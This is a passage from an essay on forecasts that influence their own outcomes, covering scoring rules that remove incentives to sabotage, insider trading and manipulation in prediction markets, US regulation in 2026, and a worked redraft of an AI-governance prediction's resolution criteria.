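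A forecast of what will happen if nobody reads it can become inaccurate once it is published, which is an advantage for warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that people who ask an oracle about future risks want predictions that will prevent what they predict. A legislator can use this kind of forecast to see how bad things could get without action.

Human forecasters could use a version of this too. The institute's forecaster could write twenty forecasts, then seal four at random. Only the sealed ones would count towards the forecaster's record. Building a useful record this way would take years. The method also assumes that the forecaster cares only about the official score, but funders and journalists would judge the sixteen published forecasts anyway. The sealed questions must also stay out of public view elsewhere. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against putting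 a hidden question to a second oracle, because the first would then be forecasting a world in which people read the second one's answer. Similarly, if a forecasting platform publishes odds on the template while the institute's own number is sealed, the compliance officer can still react to the platform's odds.

### How much published forecasts change behavior

These methods are worth the effort only if publishing a forecast substantially affects the outcome, and the evidence on this is weak. Most of it comes from elections. Skalaban found that Ronald Reagan's favourable standing in the polls helped produce a modest bandwagon effect in the 1980 US presidential election, mainly among voters with the weakest political opinions. In a US survey experiment, Besco (2016) found that partisans were less likely to support a candidate who was far behind in the polls. The effect was stronger among those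 who often discussed their vote with others.

In *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions*, Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues note that published studies differ on how strong the bandwagon and underdog effects are. They connect the bandwagon effect with mental shortcuts and the underdog effect with concern for fairness. *Bandwagon Effects in British Elections, 1885-1910* says it is still disputed which effect is more common, and suggests that the answer may depend on the country and the type of election.

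These studies are about polls and vote choice, and they don't measure how a published probability affects turnout. A forecast of near-certain victory may plausibly keep some of the leader's supporters at home, but Chan assumes this effect in a model and doesn't measure it. If the institute's forecasts have a modest influence, the distortion is small. With a slope of 0.1 and a fixed point of 70%, the best-scoring forecast is 72.5% and the true chance is 70.25%. But nobody has measured the slope for AI developers or legislators, and a handful of trackers could make it much steeper.

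The best-known test case in AI governance is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. It describes how AI systems that automate AI research could lead to superhuman AI by the end of 2027. US Vice President JD Vance said in a May 2025 interview that he had read it.

There is no good evidence that *AI 2027* changed policy. In September 2026, President Trump was still calling for leaving AI alone. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* that summer were worried about automated AI research, a concern also raised in *AI 2027*, but they had watched AI do a growing share of that research at their own companies, and many might have signed without the scenario. Any influence could also have pushed policy in either direction, since an official who believed the scenario might support a slowdown or might decide that the United States had to build the AI it describes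 before China did.

Better evidence would have to come from people who took part in particular decisions. If an official's memo cited the scenario as a reason for recommending a reporting rule, and earlier drafts had no such rule, that would be a good sign that the forecast influenced the recommendation.

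## Forecasters who gain by changing the outcome

Once a forecaster has committed to a number, being scored gives them a stake in the result. If the forecaster said p, the event is worth the difference between the two possible Brier scores, which is

p² − (1 − p)² = 2p − 1

points. At 70%, success is worth 0.4 points, the difference between 0.49 and 0.09. At 30% the formula gives −0.4, so failure is worth 0.4 points. Only someone who said 50% has nothing riding on the result.

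The engineer who signed *Pacing the Frontier* and gave the US government a 30% chance of backing it wants the effort to succeed but would score better if it failed. Few people would sabotage their own campaign to improve their score by 0.4 points. A forecaster who gave a 70% chance and could raise the chance of success by 10 percentage points would improve their expected score by only 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04, or 0.0004 when averaged over 100 forecasts.

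Some forecasters care a great deal about their scores. Sempere and Lawsen (2021) report in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* that forecasters spend long and mostly unpaid hours on these platforms. They quote a leading forecaster on CSET-Foretell about a question on antitrust lawsuits against Apple, Amazon or Facebook. The forecaster wrote that a "yes" would bring a lot of points, while a "no" would probably come only in five years, when the points would no longer matter. This forecaster had stopped reporting honest probabilities and would also have been pleased to see a lawsuit.

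Prizes for the top few places make the problem worse, because a contestant may need an unusual forecast to stand out. Sempere and Lawsen simulated a five-question tournament in which one player knew the true odds. That player raised their chance of finishing in the top three from 13.46% to 17.3% by misstating the uncertainty on two questions. A contestant who gives an unlikely event a 95% chance has a much stronger reason to help bring it about, because the outcome changes their score by 0.9 points and may decide whether they win a cash prize.

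### Rewards that never favour failure

Forecasting contests inside an organisation are risky because the forecasters are often the people doing the work. *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions* (Shi, Conitzer and Guo, 2009) warns that a company's internal market on whether a product will be released may encourage sabotage. The paper studies "principal-aligned" rules, under which no forecaster can gain by making the principal (whoever pays for the forecasts) worse off, and honest forecasting is still best for anyone who can't affect the outcome.

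A simple rule of this kind starts with a reward of 1 minus the Brier score and adds a bonus of 1 if the project succeeds:

| Forecast | Reward for success | Reward for failure | Reward for success with the bonus | Reward for failure with the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 30% | 0.51 | 0.91 | 1.51 | 0.91 |
| 70% | 0.91 | 0.51 | 1.91 | 0.51 |

With the bonus, a forecaster never earns less if the project succeeds than if it fails. The bonus doesn't depend on the forecast, so it gives an outsider no reason to misstate the probability. If the bonus were smaller, the most pessimistic forecasters would still earn more if the project failed.

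The cost rises with the number of forecasters. In one common design for a prediction market, people take turns changing a shared probability, and each is paid for how much their change improves the Brier score. The total paid for a given outcome depends only on the first and last probabilities. If the market starts at 50%, the organiser never pays more than 0.25 points, however many people take part. But anyone who lowers the probability by 20 percentage points ends up 0.4 points better off if the project fails than if it succeeds.

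A one-point bonus for success removes that motive for anyone who starts from a probability of 50%. If 20 such forecasters are each offered the bonus and the project succeeds, the bonuses add up to 20 points. At $1,000 a point, the organiser might pay $20,000, compared with at most $250 for the ordinary market. Shi and colleagues prove that every principal-aligned mechanism has this problem. In the worst case, its cost relative to that of an ordinary mechanism grows in proportion to the number of forecasters. They find a similar result when forecasters can take only certain actions.

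A funder can save money by giving the bonus only to forecasters who can affect the project. If two of the institute's staff and eighteen outsiders separately forecast whether the template will succeed, only the two staff need the bonus. The funder can score the outsiders with an ordinary Brier score.

The bonus prevents sabotage, but it gives the institute an even stronger reason to pay start-ups to adopt the template. The funder might welcome the extra adopters, but it would learn no more than before about whether developers needed the template, so a principal-aligned rule doesn't replace an exclusion clause.

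It also doesn't solve the problem in Hudson's intensive-care example, where the forecaster manipulates somebody else's decision. *Designing Markets for Daily Deals* (2013) points out that the organiser in the principal-aligned setting only observes what happened and pays, without choosing between options.

### Forecasting a finishing date

A similar problem arises when people forecast how long their own work will take. *Predicting Your Own Effort* (Bacon, Chen and colleagues, 2012) models a worker who tells a manager what they know about a task, a manager who forecasts the finishing time, and a company that scores both. The worker can't finish faster than their best effort allows, but can slow down or pretend not to have finished.

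Suppose the institute's guide would take either five or seven months of full effort, with equal probability. An honest forecast of six months would be wrong by one month either way, for a squared error of 1. The writer could instead forecast eight months, finish early and hold the guide back until the eighth month. The squared error would then be 0, but developers would get the guide one or three months later than necessary.

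Bacon and colleagues describe a family of rules that avoid this. One member of the family is

−20x + 2xy − y²,

where x is the actual time in months, y is the forecast, and higher scores are better.

| Forecast | Actual time | Squared error (lower is better) | Score under the new rule (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5 | 1 | −76 |
| 6 | 6 | 0 | −84 |
| 6 | 7 | 1 | −92 |
| 8 | 6 | 4 | −88 |
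| 8 | 8 | 0 | −96 |

Finishing at six months, as forecast, scores −84, while delaying to eight months, as forecast, scores −96. The honest forecast for the guide also averages −84, because the guide is equally likely to take five or seven months. Raising the forecast to eight months without slowing down would average −88.

The rule works because it penalizes delay as well as error. Each extra month lowers the score by 20 − 2y points, which is 8 points for a forecast of six months and 4 points for a forecast of eight. The penalty is zero for a forecast of ten months, and for longer forecasts delay would raise the score. For longer tasks, the company would have to replace 20 with a number at least twice the longest forecast it allows.

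Under other rules, the worker and manager may have an incentive to collude. Suppose the worker's score is 2y − x, which rewards speed, while the manager is scored by squared error. If they agree on a forecast of eight months and the worker slows down to match it, the worker's score rises from 6 to 8 and the manager's error is zero. If both are scored by the new rule instead, the same agreement lowers each person's score by 12 points.

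Bacon and colleagues assume that nobody can pass off an unfinished task as finished. That is reasonable for some software, but a guide can look complete and still be poor. A writer who loses eight points a month might rush the last few chapters, so the institute would also need to check the guide's quality. It could ask two developers to fill in the template using only the guide, and count the guide as finished once both succeed.

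The researchers also let the worker split off parts of a task and forecast them separately. They found that the case for splitting is stronger when the parts' finishing times are positively correlated. For example, if the first half of the guide takes longer than expected, the second half probably will too, and the writer can account for that in a new forecast.

Sometimes the person paying for a forecast wants it to fulfil itself. Oka, Todo and colleagues, in *Predicting Own Action*, consider a requester who collects real-world data from crowd workers and wants to know in advance what they will do. If a score encourages workers to do what they predicted, the requester can use their predictions to plan. A developer waiting for the institute's guide would benefit in the same way, as long as nobody took the forecast's accuracy as evidence of good judgment about other matters.

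### Traders who decide the result

The stakes can be much higher in a prediction market, where people trade contracts that typically pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Someone who buys 50,000 contracts at 10 cents each spends $5,000 and receives $50,000 if the event happens, which may be enough to make them try to cause it.

Barring everyone with power over an event from forecasting it would often exclude the people who know the most about it. *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly* (Chakraborty and Das, 2014) gives the example of a congressional staffer who has a better idea than the public of how a key vote will go and can also influence it.

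Their model has two traders, Alice and Bob, who each control half of the result. They might be two members of a standards committee deciding how much of the template to adopt. The result is 1 if both vote yes, 0 if both vote no, and ½ if they split. Alice trades first, moving the market price from its starting point of 50%. Bob may then trade, and then both vote. Each has a private opinion on how to vote but can ignore it for profit.

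Suppose the market pays each trader the amount by which they reduce the squared error. If Alice raises the price from 50% to 75% and both vote yes, she earns 0.1875 and Bob earns 0.0625 by moving the price to 100%. Bob could instead vote no, which makes the result ½, and earn the same 0.0625 by moving the price back to 50%. If Alice had raised the price to 90%, Bob would earn 0.01 by voting yes and 0.16 by voting no, so he would vote no.

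Alice therefore raises the price only to 75%, the highest price at which Bob has no reason to act against her. If she expects Bob's private opinion to be no, she lowers it to 25% instead. Observers learn which way Alice thinks Bob leans, but not how confident she is, because the price would be the same whether she was 55% or 95% sure.

The price is more informative if Bob is very unlikely to trade. Chakraborty and Das assume that Bob votes honestly if he doesn't trade, so Alice's price reflects her estimate of his vote. If Alice is 75% sure that Bob's honest vote would be yes, for example, she sets the collusive price instead once his chance of trading exceeds about 5%.

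A ban on insiders that works nine times out of ten would fail in this example. The example is a deliberately bad case, with only two voters of equal power, and it doesn't apply to large elections, where one trader's vote hardly matters. Many decisions about AI rules are closer to it, because a few officials make them.

People can also make money by moving the price without affecting the event. Sempere and Lawsen recount how, in 2017, an unknown group called Delphi Analytica published a poll that showed the musician Kid Rock leading Senator Debbie Stabenow in Michigan. On the betting site PredictIt, the price of a Stabenow win fell from 78 cents to as low as 63 and finished the day at 70. The group denied trying to move the market. Anyone who had bought at 63 cents could have sold at 70 that day, long before the election. In AI governance, a false rumour about a draft law could move prices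 in the same way.

### Knowing the result and causing it

*Prediction Markets and Market Misconduct* (Levin, Deegan and colleagues, 2026) separates two risks that public debate tends to group together as insider trading. "Informational risk" arises when a trader uses confidential information they have a duty to protect, and "structural risk" arises when a trader has power over the event.

In one example of informational risk, a Google engineer allegedly traded on the company's "Year in Search" rankings before they were public. US authorities pursued the case in 2026. *Why Prediction Markets and Securities Markets Require Different Regulatory Priorities* (Macey and Enriques, 2026) reports that the engineer made about $1.2 million. The engineer could profit without changing what anyone had searched for.

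Causing the event can be much easier. At the end of Coinbase's earnings call in October 2025, chief executive Brian Armstrong recited words that people had bet would come up on the call, including "Bitcoin", "staking" and "Web3". Traders who had bet on those words won because he decided to say them. This took him a few seconds, and he didn't need secret information or a bet of his own.

Some people have both inside information and the power to change the outcome. ABC News' *'Survival is at stake'* (2026) notes that Kalshi suspended three congressional candidates for betting on their own races. A candidate knows about private polls and campaign plans, and can also lose on purpose. A candidate who bets on losing gains from failure, as the pessimistic forecaster does, whereas betting on winning at least gives a candidate a reason to campaign harder.

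An organiser can deal with secret information by publishing it or by closing the market before anyone could learn it. Neither remedy would have helped with the Coinbase call, because the chief executive could have decided what to say at any moment.

### US rules in December 2026

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates event contracts on US exchanges. Its main anti-fraud provision, Rule 180.1, bans deception in connection with these contracts but creates no general duty to disclose non-public information. Levin and colleagues explain that a trader with confidential information generally breaks the rule only by obtaining or using that information deceptively, in breach of a duty to its source. A trader who tries to influence the event can also face legal liability or discipline by the exchange, and some exchanges ban more than the law does.

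The CFTC is tightening its rules. It has warned platforms that bets on whether someone will say certain words, meet someone or attend an event carry a heightened risk of manipulation, which platforms must address before listing such bets (Law360, *CFTC Warns Prediction Platforms Of 'Mention Market' Risks*). On 23 November 2026 it announced a final rule on data reporting (Crowdfund Insider, *CFTC Publishes Final Rule Concerning Data Reporting Requirements For Certain Event Contracts*, 2026). From 29 January 2027, exchanges will have to collect data on traders' identities (Tupikova, *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule*, 2026).

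The CFTC can also block contracts involving certain listed activities, such as war, if it finds them contrary to the public interest. In June it proposed a clearer procedure for these decisions, a definition of "gaming", and a test for when a contract "involves" a listed activity in *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026). The public could comment until 27 July.

Congress has moved more slowly. Grigera Naón (2026) reports in *Senate passes first-ever prediction market bill* that the Senate passed the DEATH BETS Act on 19 November, the first bill on prediction markets to clear either chamber. The bill, which still needed to pass the House, would ban contracts on terrorism, assassination, war, US military operations and individual deaths, including contracts that depend mainly on a death without mentioning one.

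Kalshi had already tried to exclude death through its own criteria. Its market on whether Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, would leave office had a rule that death would not count. After he was killed, Kalshi declined to pay traders who had bet that he would leave, and a dispute followed. The rule removed a reward for assassination. But some traders evidently hadn't expected it to decide their bet, so an exclusion this important belongs in the question itself.

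Other bills would restrict who can bet:

- The Stop Lawmakers From Predicting Act would ban members of Congress from betting on policy and elections, reports Revell (2026), in *New bill would ban lawmakers, their families from betting on prediction markets*.
- A bipartisan bill from Congresswoman Maggie Goodlander would ban prediction-market betting and stock trading by senior officials, according to Dawson (2026), in *New bill aims to ban stock trading and prediction market betting*.

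A House committee also approved a partial ban on 24 June, according to Roll Call's *House panel advances partial prediction market ban* (2026). Bills that don't become law before the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse, and sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

In the meantime, the exchanges do much of the policing. Kalshi bars salaried campaign staff from its election markets and compares traders' names with campaign records from the Federal Election Commission. Its head of enforcement told ABC News that this had prevented hundreds of cases of insider trading. Grigera Naón reports that in November Kalshi also paused trading on President Trump's public remarks.

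### Whether to copy securities law

Most of the proposals would apply some version of the stock market's insider-trading rules to prediction markets. Macey and Enriques think this would be a mistake. Stock markets finance companies and hold people's savings, whereas prediction markets are side bets with less than $500 million in outstanding contracts. The only benefit of prediction markets to society is an estimate of how likely something is, and better-informed traders improve that estimate.

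They are much more worried about "corruption-prone" contracts, whose outcomes a trader can influence. Their examples include a referee's next call, a chief executive's words on an earnings call and a congressman's attendance at the State of the Union. They want exchanges to refuse to list such contracts, because surveillance afterwards comes too late. Insurance law has taken the same approach since 1774 by barring people from insuring strangers' lives, which removes a motive for murder instead of relying on prosecution afterwards.

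Some of the evidence for their view is weaker than it looks. Macey and Enriques report that platforms or researchers flagged fewer than 1,000 of 1.7 million accounts for insider trading, and that these accounts made up about 0.2% of the volume. Those figures leave out insiders whom nobody caught. Every dollar an insider wins comes from another trader, and if ordinary traders expect to lose to insiders, many may leave. The price might then become less accurate, even though the remaining traders know more.

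Still, their distinction is the right one for forecasts about AI governance. A well-informed official who improves a forecast helps its readers, although the official may have broken a duty of secrecy. An official who changes the policy to win a bet also improves the forecast, but the public gets a worse policy.

### A question that one signature can settle

In a 2026 Metaculus contest with a $10,000 prize pool, forecasters predicted whether the United States would enact a statute or issue an executive order on AI safety that year. A statute normally needs a majority in both chambers of Congress as well as the president's signature, but an executive order needs only the signature. Anyone who could get the president to sign one could therefore make the answer yes.

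Suppose a platform asks whether the president will sign an AI safety executive order by 31 December 2027, and the forecasters say 10%. A White House adviser who had also said 10% would score 0.8 Brier points better if the president didn't sign than if the president did. An adviser who had bought 50,000 "yes" contracts at 10 cents each would gain $45,000 if the president signed.

The adviser can change a contract's outcome without changing the policy. If the order is ready in late December, moving the signing from 30 December to 4 January makes almost no difference to the country, yet it turns a "yes" into a "no". Adding the word "safety" to the title of an order on government software could turn a "no" into a "yes". Macey and Enriques' proposal would let exchanges rebut the presumption against a contract. An exchange could argue that a president is unlikely to adopt a national AI policy because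 of someone's bet, but that argument doesn't address changes to an order's date or title.

Better criteria can make it less profitable for forecasters to change the outcome. A contract could pay $1 for an order signed on 1 January 2027 and about 0.27 cents less for each day after that, reaching zero after a year. A five-day delay would then change the payout by about 1.4 cents, rather than the full dollar possible under a contract that pays $1 or nothing based on a single deadline. A scored contest could similarly have forecasters predict the date of the order.

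The criteria should also define the order by what it requires. For example, the order might have to require a named federal agency to test the most capable AI models before their release. An adviser could still persuade the president to include such a requirement, but that would be much harder than changing a title and would need more people to agree.

Even with better criteria, the president and a few advisers would decide the result. A platform that lists the question therefore needs rules for who can take part.

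### Who should disclose, abstain or stay out

The amount of control someone has over the order matters more than their job title:

| Person | What they can do | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| The president and staff who draft, approve or schedule the order | Cause, stop or delay it | No bets and no scored forecasts |
| Other officials and company staff who have seen or can edit an unpublished draft | Use secret information or change the wording | No bets and no scored forecasts while the draft is secret |
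| People who campaign for or against the order, and their funders | Try to persuade the people who decide | No bets; scored forecasts with a published disclosure |
| The resolver | Decide what counts as an AI safety order | Abstain from betting and forecasting |
| Everyone else | Very little | No special rule |

The first two groups should stay out of scored contests even when no money is involved, because unpaid forecasters can care about their scores too. A contest can also reduce the temptation by scoring people over many questions and not publishing the winners' names, as Sempere and Lawsen suggest for prizes that bring prestige.

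Campaigners are harder to classify. If the institute lobbied for the order, its director could make a phone call that helped bring it about, but so could hundreds of other people. Barring them all would remove many of the people who follow AI policy most closely. A short disclosure should be enough, such as "My employer has lobbied for this order and would receive funding under it." The platform could publish the median forecast with and without these people to show whether their forecasts change it.

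A person can move between groups. Executives of AI companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence would normally count as campaigners, but an executive who receives a draft order for comment should stop forecasting until the order is public.

These rules would be hard to enforce. Kalshi can look up salaried campaign staff in public records, but there is no public list of everyone who has seen a draft executive order. Under the CFTC's new rule, exchanges will learn who their traders are, but not which of them the White House has called. A platform would have to ask people to declare their involvement, then take away the winnings of anyone who lied.

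Barring insiders also has a cost in accuracy. Suppose there is a 20% chance that an order is nearly ready. If it is, the president will sign it by the deadline with a probability of 80%, and otherwise with a probability of 5%. Outsiders who don't know whether the order is nearly ready should forecast

0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 20%,

with an expected Brier score of 0.16. An official who knows would forecast 80% or 5% and expect a score of 0.07. Without the official, the forecast loses more than half of the accuracy that was available.

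The usual loss of accuracy may be smaller. Macey and Enriques cite research finding that about 3% of accounts drive the accuracy of prices, mostly by processing public information faster and correcting other traders' biases. These traders could still take part. But that result describes prediction markets in general, and for an executive order, people in a handful of offices may have most of the useful information.

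The platform could invite barred officials to publish unscored forecasts under their own names. They couldn't gain from the contest, although an official who wanted to pressure the president might exaggerate. Officials often can't reveal what is in a draft order, even if they have no bet on it. In that case the platform should accept a less accurate forecast, because the alternative is rewarding people for leaking the order or changing it.

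Someone may also gain power over an event after forecasting it. Suppose an outside expert forecasts in March a 10% chance that the president will sign, then joins the White House in June. Freezing the forecast is not enough, because the expert would still gain 0.8 points if the president didn't sign. The platform should void the forecast on the day of the appointment, and the expert should sell any contracts before starting work.

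## One prediction redrafted and tested

The institute originally gave a 70% chance that five AI developers would adopt its template and ten policy documents would cite it by 31 December 2027. The word "adopted" most needs a clearer definition, because a company can announce that it "supports" the template without changing anything its staff do. Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist* advises against questions that depend on someone saying particular words, such as when the losing candidate in the 2020 US presidential election would concede. People under pressure often choose vague words, and forecasters then argue about what those words meant.

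The new version therefore ignores announcements. It counts a developer only if the company has published a policy that requires the template or has filed an incident report on it. It also lowers the target for documents from ten to five, because the institute's own no longer count. The full text is:

> By 31 December 2027, at least five AI developers with no tie to the institute will use its incident-reporting template, and at least five policy documents by others will cite it. Probability: 25%.
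>
> 1. The prediction is void if the institute has not published the final template, with all fourteen questions, by 31 March 2027.
> 2. "AI developers" are the forty companies on the list published with this prediction. A developer uses the template if, by the deadline, it has published a policy requiring its staff to report incidents on it or filed an incident report on it with a regulator. A policy must still be in force when the resolver checks in January 2028. Announcements and pledges do not count.
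> 3. A policy document is a law, official guidance, a technical standard or a research report about AI policy. It must appear by the deadline and name the template. Each organisation counts once.
> 4. A form that contains at least twelve of the fourteen questions, apart from small edits, counts as the template whatever its name. A document that reproduces such a form cites the template, with or without credit.
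> 5. The excluded parties are the institute, its staff, board members, funders, grantees and contractors, the template's co-authors, and anyone who had such a tie in the twelve months before the adoption or publication. If a funder is part of a government, only the office that made the grant is excluded.
> 6. A developer does not count if it is an excluded party, if an excluded party owns at least a quarter of it, or if an excluded party paid or promised to pay it to use the template. More than five working days of free help counts as payment.
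> 7. A document does not count if an excluded party is one of its authors or signatories, paid for it or published it first. Laws and official guidance count even if an excluded party suggested their wording.
> 8. The resolver accepts only the developer's policy, a regulator's document or a written reply from the developer as evidence of use, and only the document itself as evidence of a citation. Evidence may arrive until 15 January 2028, but the event must have happened by the deadline.
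> 9. The resolver traces each piece of evidence to whoever observed the fact, merges pieces with the same origin, and drops any whose origin is unknown or is an excluded party.
> 10. The resolver is the outsider named with this prediction, or the named replacement. A third party holds the resolver's fee. The resolver publishes a draft result by 31 January 2028 and a final one after two weeks for objections.
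> 11. Before the institute publishes this prediction, five outside forecasters estimate the chance that at least five of the forty developers will share one incident form by the deadline, whoever wrote it. Each gives one estimate with the template and one without it. The resolver reports the two medians next to the result.
> 12. The prediction is true only if both counts reach five. The resolver follows the wording of these rules where it is clear. Where it is unclear, the resolver chooses the reading that best shows whether outsiders use the template. If items still in doubt would change the result, the resolver cancels the prediction and publishes the counts with and without them.

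### Eight test events

Before publishing a draft, the institute can invent awkward events and apply the rules to each of them.

| Event | Old text | New text |
|---|---|---|
| A company owned by one of the institute's funders adopts the template | Counts | Doesn't count |
| A regulator copies the whole template into its guidance without credit | Probably doesn't count, because copying isn't citing | Counts as one document |
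| A former employee of the institute writes a report that cites the template | Counts | Doesn't count if the employee left in the previous twelve months; otherwise counts |
| A rival standard absorbs the template | Unclear, because developers then adopt the rival's form | Developers that use the rival's form count if at least twelve questions survive |
| A law makes the template compulsory | Unclear whether obeying a law is "adopting" | The law counts as one document, and developers count once they publish a policy or file a report |
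| The institute closes in mid-2027 | Unclear, because nobody is left to judge | No effect if it has already published the template |
| The only evidence of an adoption is a post on the institute's blog | Counts | Doesn't count unless the developer or a regulator confirms it |
| An adopter says that it acted because of the forecast | Counts | Counts |

The first event exposed a gap in the institute's first draft of the exclusion clause. The draft stopped funders from paying developers to adopt the template, but adoption by a funder's own company could still have counted. The sixth clause now covers ownership too.

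The rival standard is one of the two hardest cases. Suppose an industry group publishes a 26-question form in September 2027, with eleven questions taken from the institute's template, and seven developers switch to the new form. Under the old text, the institute could claim all seven as adopters, while the group could say that nobody uses the institute's template any more. Under the new text, none of the seven count, but all of them would have counted if the group had copied one more question.

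Any threshold has this problem. Twelve is a reasonable choice because a form with nearly all the questions, in nearly the same words, almost certainly came from the template. With a threshold of five, the resolver might count forms that share only standard questions, such as when the incident began. The resolver should still publish how many questions survived, so a reader can see that a count of eleven was a near miss.

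If someone from the institute helped write the rival standard, it would be joint work, so it wouldn't count as a policy document under one half of the prediction. Developers that used it could still count under the other half, because they made their own decisions.

If the law takes effect in July 2027, developers may start filing reports on the template within weeks, and the adoption half of the prediction could easily come true. Those reports would show that legislators wanted the template, but not that developers did, so the resolver should note which adopters were legally required to use it.

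Suppose the governor signs the law in October 2027 and it takes effect on 1 January 2028. Unless five developers publish their policies early, the prediction will be false on 31 December, even though developers will have to use the template the next day. The wording is clear, so under the twelfth clause it decides the outcome, even if the result seems perverse. The institute could have added "or a law requires it" to the prediction, but then a single vote could make the half about adoption true. A separate forecast about the law would be better.

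### Estimating the probability again

The redraft removes many ways for the prediction to come true, so the old 70% no longer applies. Suppose the institute thought each of the forty developers had a 16% chance of counting as an adopter under the old text. If they decide independently, the chance of at least five adopters is 79%. Suppose also that, with five adopters, there was an 89% chance of ten citing documents. The old prediction then had a probability of

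0.79 × 0.89 ≈ 70%.

Under the new text, companies that only make an announcement or need to be paid no longer count. If that lowers each developer's chance from 16% to 10%, the chance of at least five adopters falls to 37%. A modest change for each company more than halves the chance of reaching the target. If the chance of enough documents also falls to 68%, even with the lower target, the new probability is

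0.37 × 0.68 ≈ 25%.

These numbers are invented, and developers that copy each other don't decide independently. But if the true chance is 25%, keeping the old forecast of 70% would give an expected Brier score of 0.39, which is worse than the score of about 0.19 for a forecast of 25%.

Past results are a useful check. Of the questions Bosse and colleagues generated, 29% resolved "yes", and the share on Metaculus is about 30%. They also noticed that questions about whether a large institution would carry out an announced plan within three months almost always resolved "no". If a big developer tells the institute in October 2027 that it plans to adopt the template, the institute shouldn't expect it to publish a policy by December.

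Two real forecasting questions show how much the exact event can matter. Around the middle of 2026, forecasters gave a 21% chance on Metaculus' *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order*. A Polymarket contract that required a signed bill was priced at 9%, according to ClearMarket's *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety bill before 2027?*. An executive order could settle the first question but not the second.

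Wording probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Manifold's *[ACX 2026] Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute* copies its result from Metaculus, yet it stood at 26% in another snapshot from 2026. Odds can differ by several points between crowds and dates even when the criteria are the same.

The institute should publish the redraft as a new prediction and keep the old one on its record. Metaculus strongly discourages changes after a question opens, since they can affect forecasts that people have already made. Gil's options include cancelling a faulty question when its replacement opens, and closing it to new forecasts but still scoring it under its original rules. The old prediction is too vague to score fairly, so the institute should cancel it and explain why. If the institute just replaced 70% with 25%, readers might think it had become more pessimistic about the template.

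### The cost of long criteria

The new text is about 500 words, more than twenty times as long as the old one. *How to write forecasting questions*, a blog post whose author has created nearly two hundred prediction markets, recommends keeping questions short because ["long paragraphs turn people off"].

*How to write forecasting questions* suggests stating separately, for each market, what would make the answer "yes", "no" or "not applicable". In its example about whether Spain will still have glaciers in 2033, the last glacier might vanish before any institution declares the country glacier-free, a gap the author noticed and accepted.

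Every added clause can also cause a dispute. If each of the twelve clauses had an independent 2% chance of causing one, the chance of at least one dispute would be about 22%. Metaculus tells its moderators to remove any complicating detail that doesn't make a question more insightful and lets writers move necessary but boring details into the fine print.

Very short criteria cause problems too. Manifold's *10 year moratorium on any regulation on AI through Budget reconciliation bill?* (2025) began with little more than a rule that the answer was "yes" if the bill passed with the moratorium still in it. Traders then asked about a watered-down version that would penalise states for regulating AI. The market's creator issued one clarification after another, and by 27 June a penalty of $500 million per state meant "no", while $40 billion "would require further investigation". On 1 July the creator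 reversed the resolution and closed the market while working out what the result should be.

A missing sentence about dates can matter just as much. Polymarket asked whether the company Strategy, formerly MicroStrategy, would sell any bitcoin by 31 May 2026. The company sold 32 bitcoins in the last six days of May but disclosed the sale on 1 June. According to DeFi Rate's *Polymarket Trader Loses $500K After Rules Change on Microstrategy BTC Market*, the price of "yes" jumped to 81% within hours, then collapsed when Polymarket clarified that the date of confirmation mattered, not the date of sale. The Defiant's *$60M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale Puts UMA's Token-Voting Oracle* reports that the contract drew over $60 million in trading and that traders challenged two proposed "no" results. The last sentence of the template's eighth clause would prevent the same argument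 about a policy that a developer adopts in late December.

The institute could spare most readers the full text by putting only the opening sentence and the probability in its newsletter, with a link to the twelve clauses. The opening sentence must then be accurate by itself, which is why it mentions developers "with no tie to the institute".

### Unintended routes to "yes"

Even detailed criteria can leave an easy way for a prediction to come true. *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (2026) describes a market on whether US forces would enter Iran. Traders agreed that a rescue operation involving an F-15E fighter jet didn't count, and the price fell to nearly zero, but the market resolved "yes".

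Someone can also change the source. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* recounts a Polymarket question about whether Russia would capture the Ukrainian town of Myrnohrad. Polymarket relied on maps from the Institute for the Study of War, a US think tank, to resolve it. A few hours before the deadline, the map wrongly showed the town as captured. Polymarket resolved the question as "yes", and the supposed advance then disappeared from the map. The think tank said the update was unapproved.

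A developer could do something similar by posting a policy on 31 December and deleting it the next day, so the second clause requires the policy to be in force in January too. The half of the prediction about documents was even easier to game, because one professor could have published five short reports that name the template. The third clause therefore counts each organisation only once.

The institute could pay outsiders to look for more routes before it publishes the prediction. Gil notes that Polymarket has offered bounties of hundreds of dollars for finding flaws in resolution criteria. Bounties of that size would cost the institute little compared with the $45,000 it spent on the three start-ups.

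### Wording against intent

In February 2026 the rapper Cardi B danced in Bad Bunny's Super Bowl halftime show, but it was unclear whether she was singing. *Prop bet chaos as Kalshi calls Cardi B's Super Bowl cameo* (Cohen, 2026) reports that traders had bet more than $47.3 million on Kalshi's market about who would perform. Kalshi judged the case ambiguous and settled at the last price before it paused trading, 26 cents for "yes" and 74 cents for "no". One "yes" trader complained to the CFTC and asked for $3,700. Polymarket decided that she had performed, according to Bloomberg's *Kalshi, Polymarket Diverge on Handling of Iran War Predictions* (2026).

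Both decisions are defensible. "Perform" can include dancing, but some traders probably thought they were betting on who would sing. Defining the word would have settled this case, but Astral Codex Ten is right that nobody can specify every possible state of the world in advance, so the criteria also need a rule for unforeseen cases.

Platforms handle such cases differently. On Polymarket, a question's written rules take priority over its title (Nechepurenko, 2026, *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*). Metaculus assumes that a question is about the true answer, not about what a named source reports, unless the writer stresses otherwise. The RAND Forecasting Initiative excluded several things from substantive AI regulation, including executive orders and research funding, and its staff would judge anything else by the "spirit" of the question. The crowd's final forecast was a 1% chance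 that a qualifying law would pass, and none did.

Gil explains that when a question's wording and intent diverge, forecasters who foresee the problem will predict what the wording will produce, so the person who asked learns less about the real question. Forecasters who don't foresee it still give that person useful forecasts, but may get bad scores for them.

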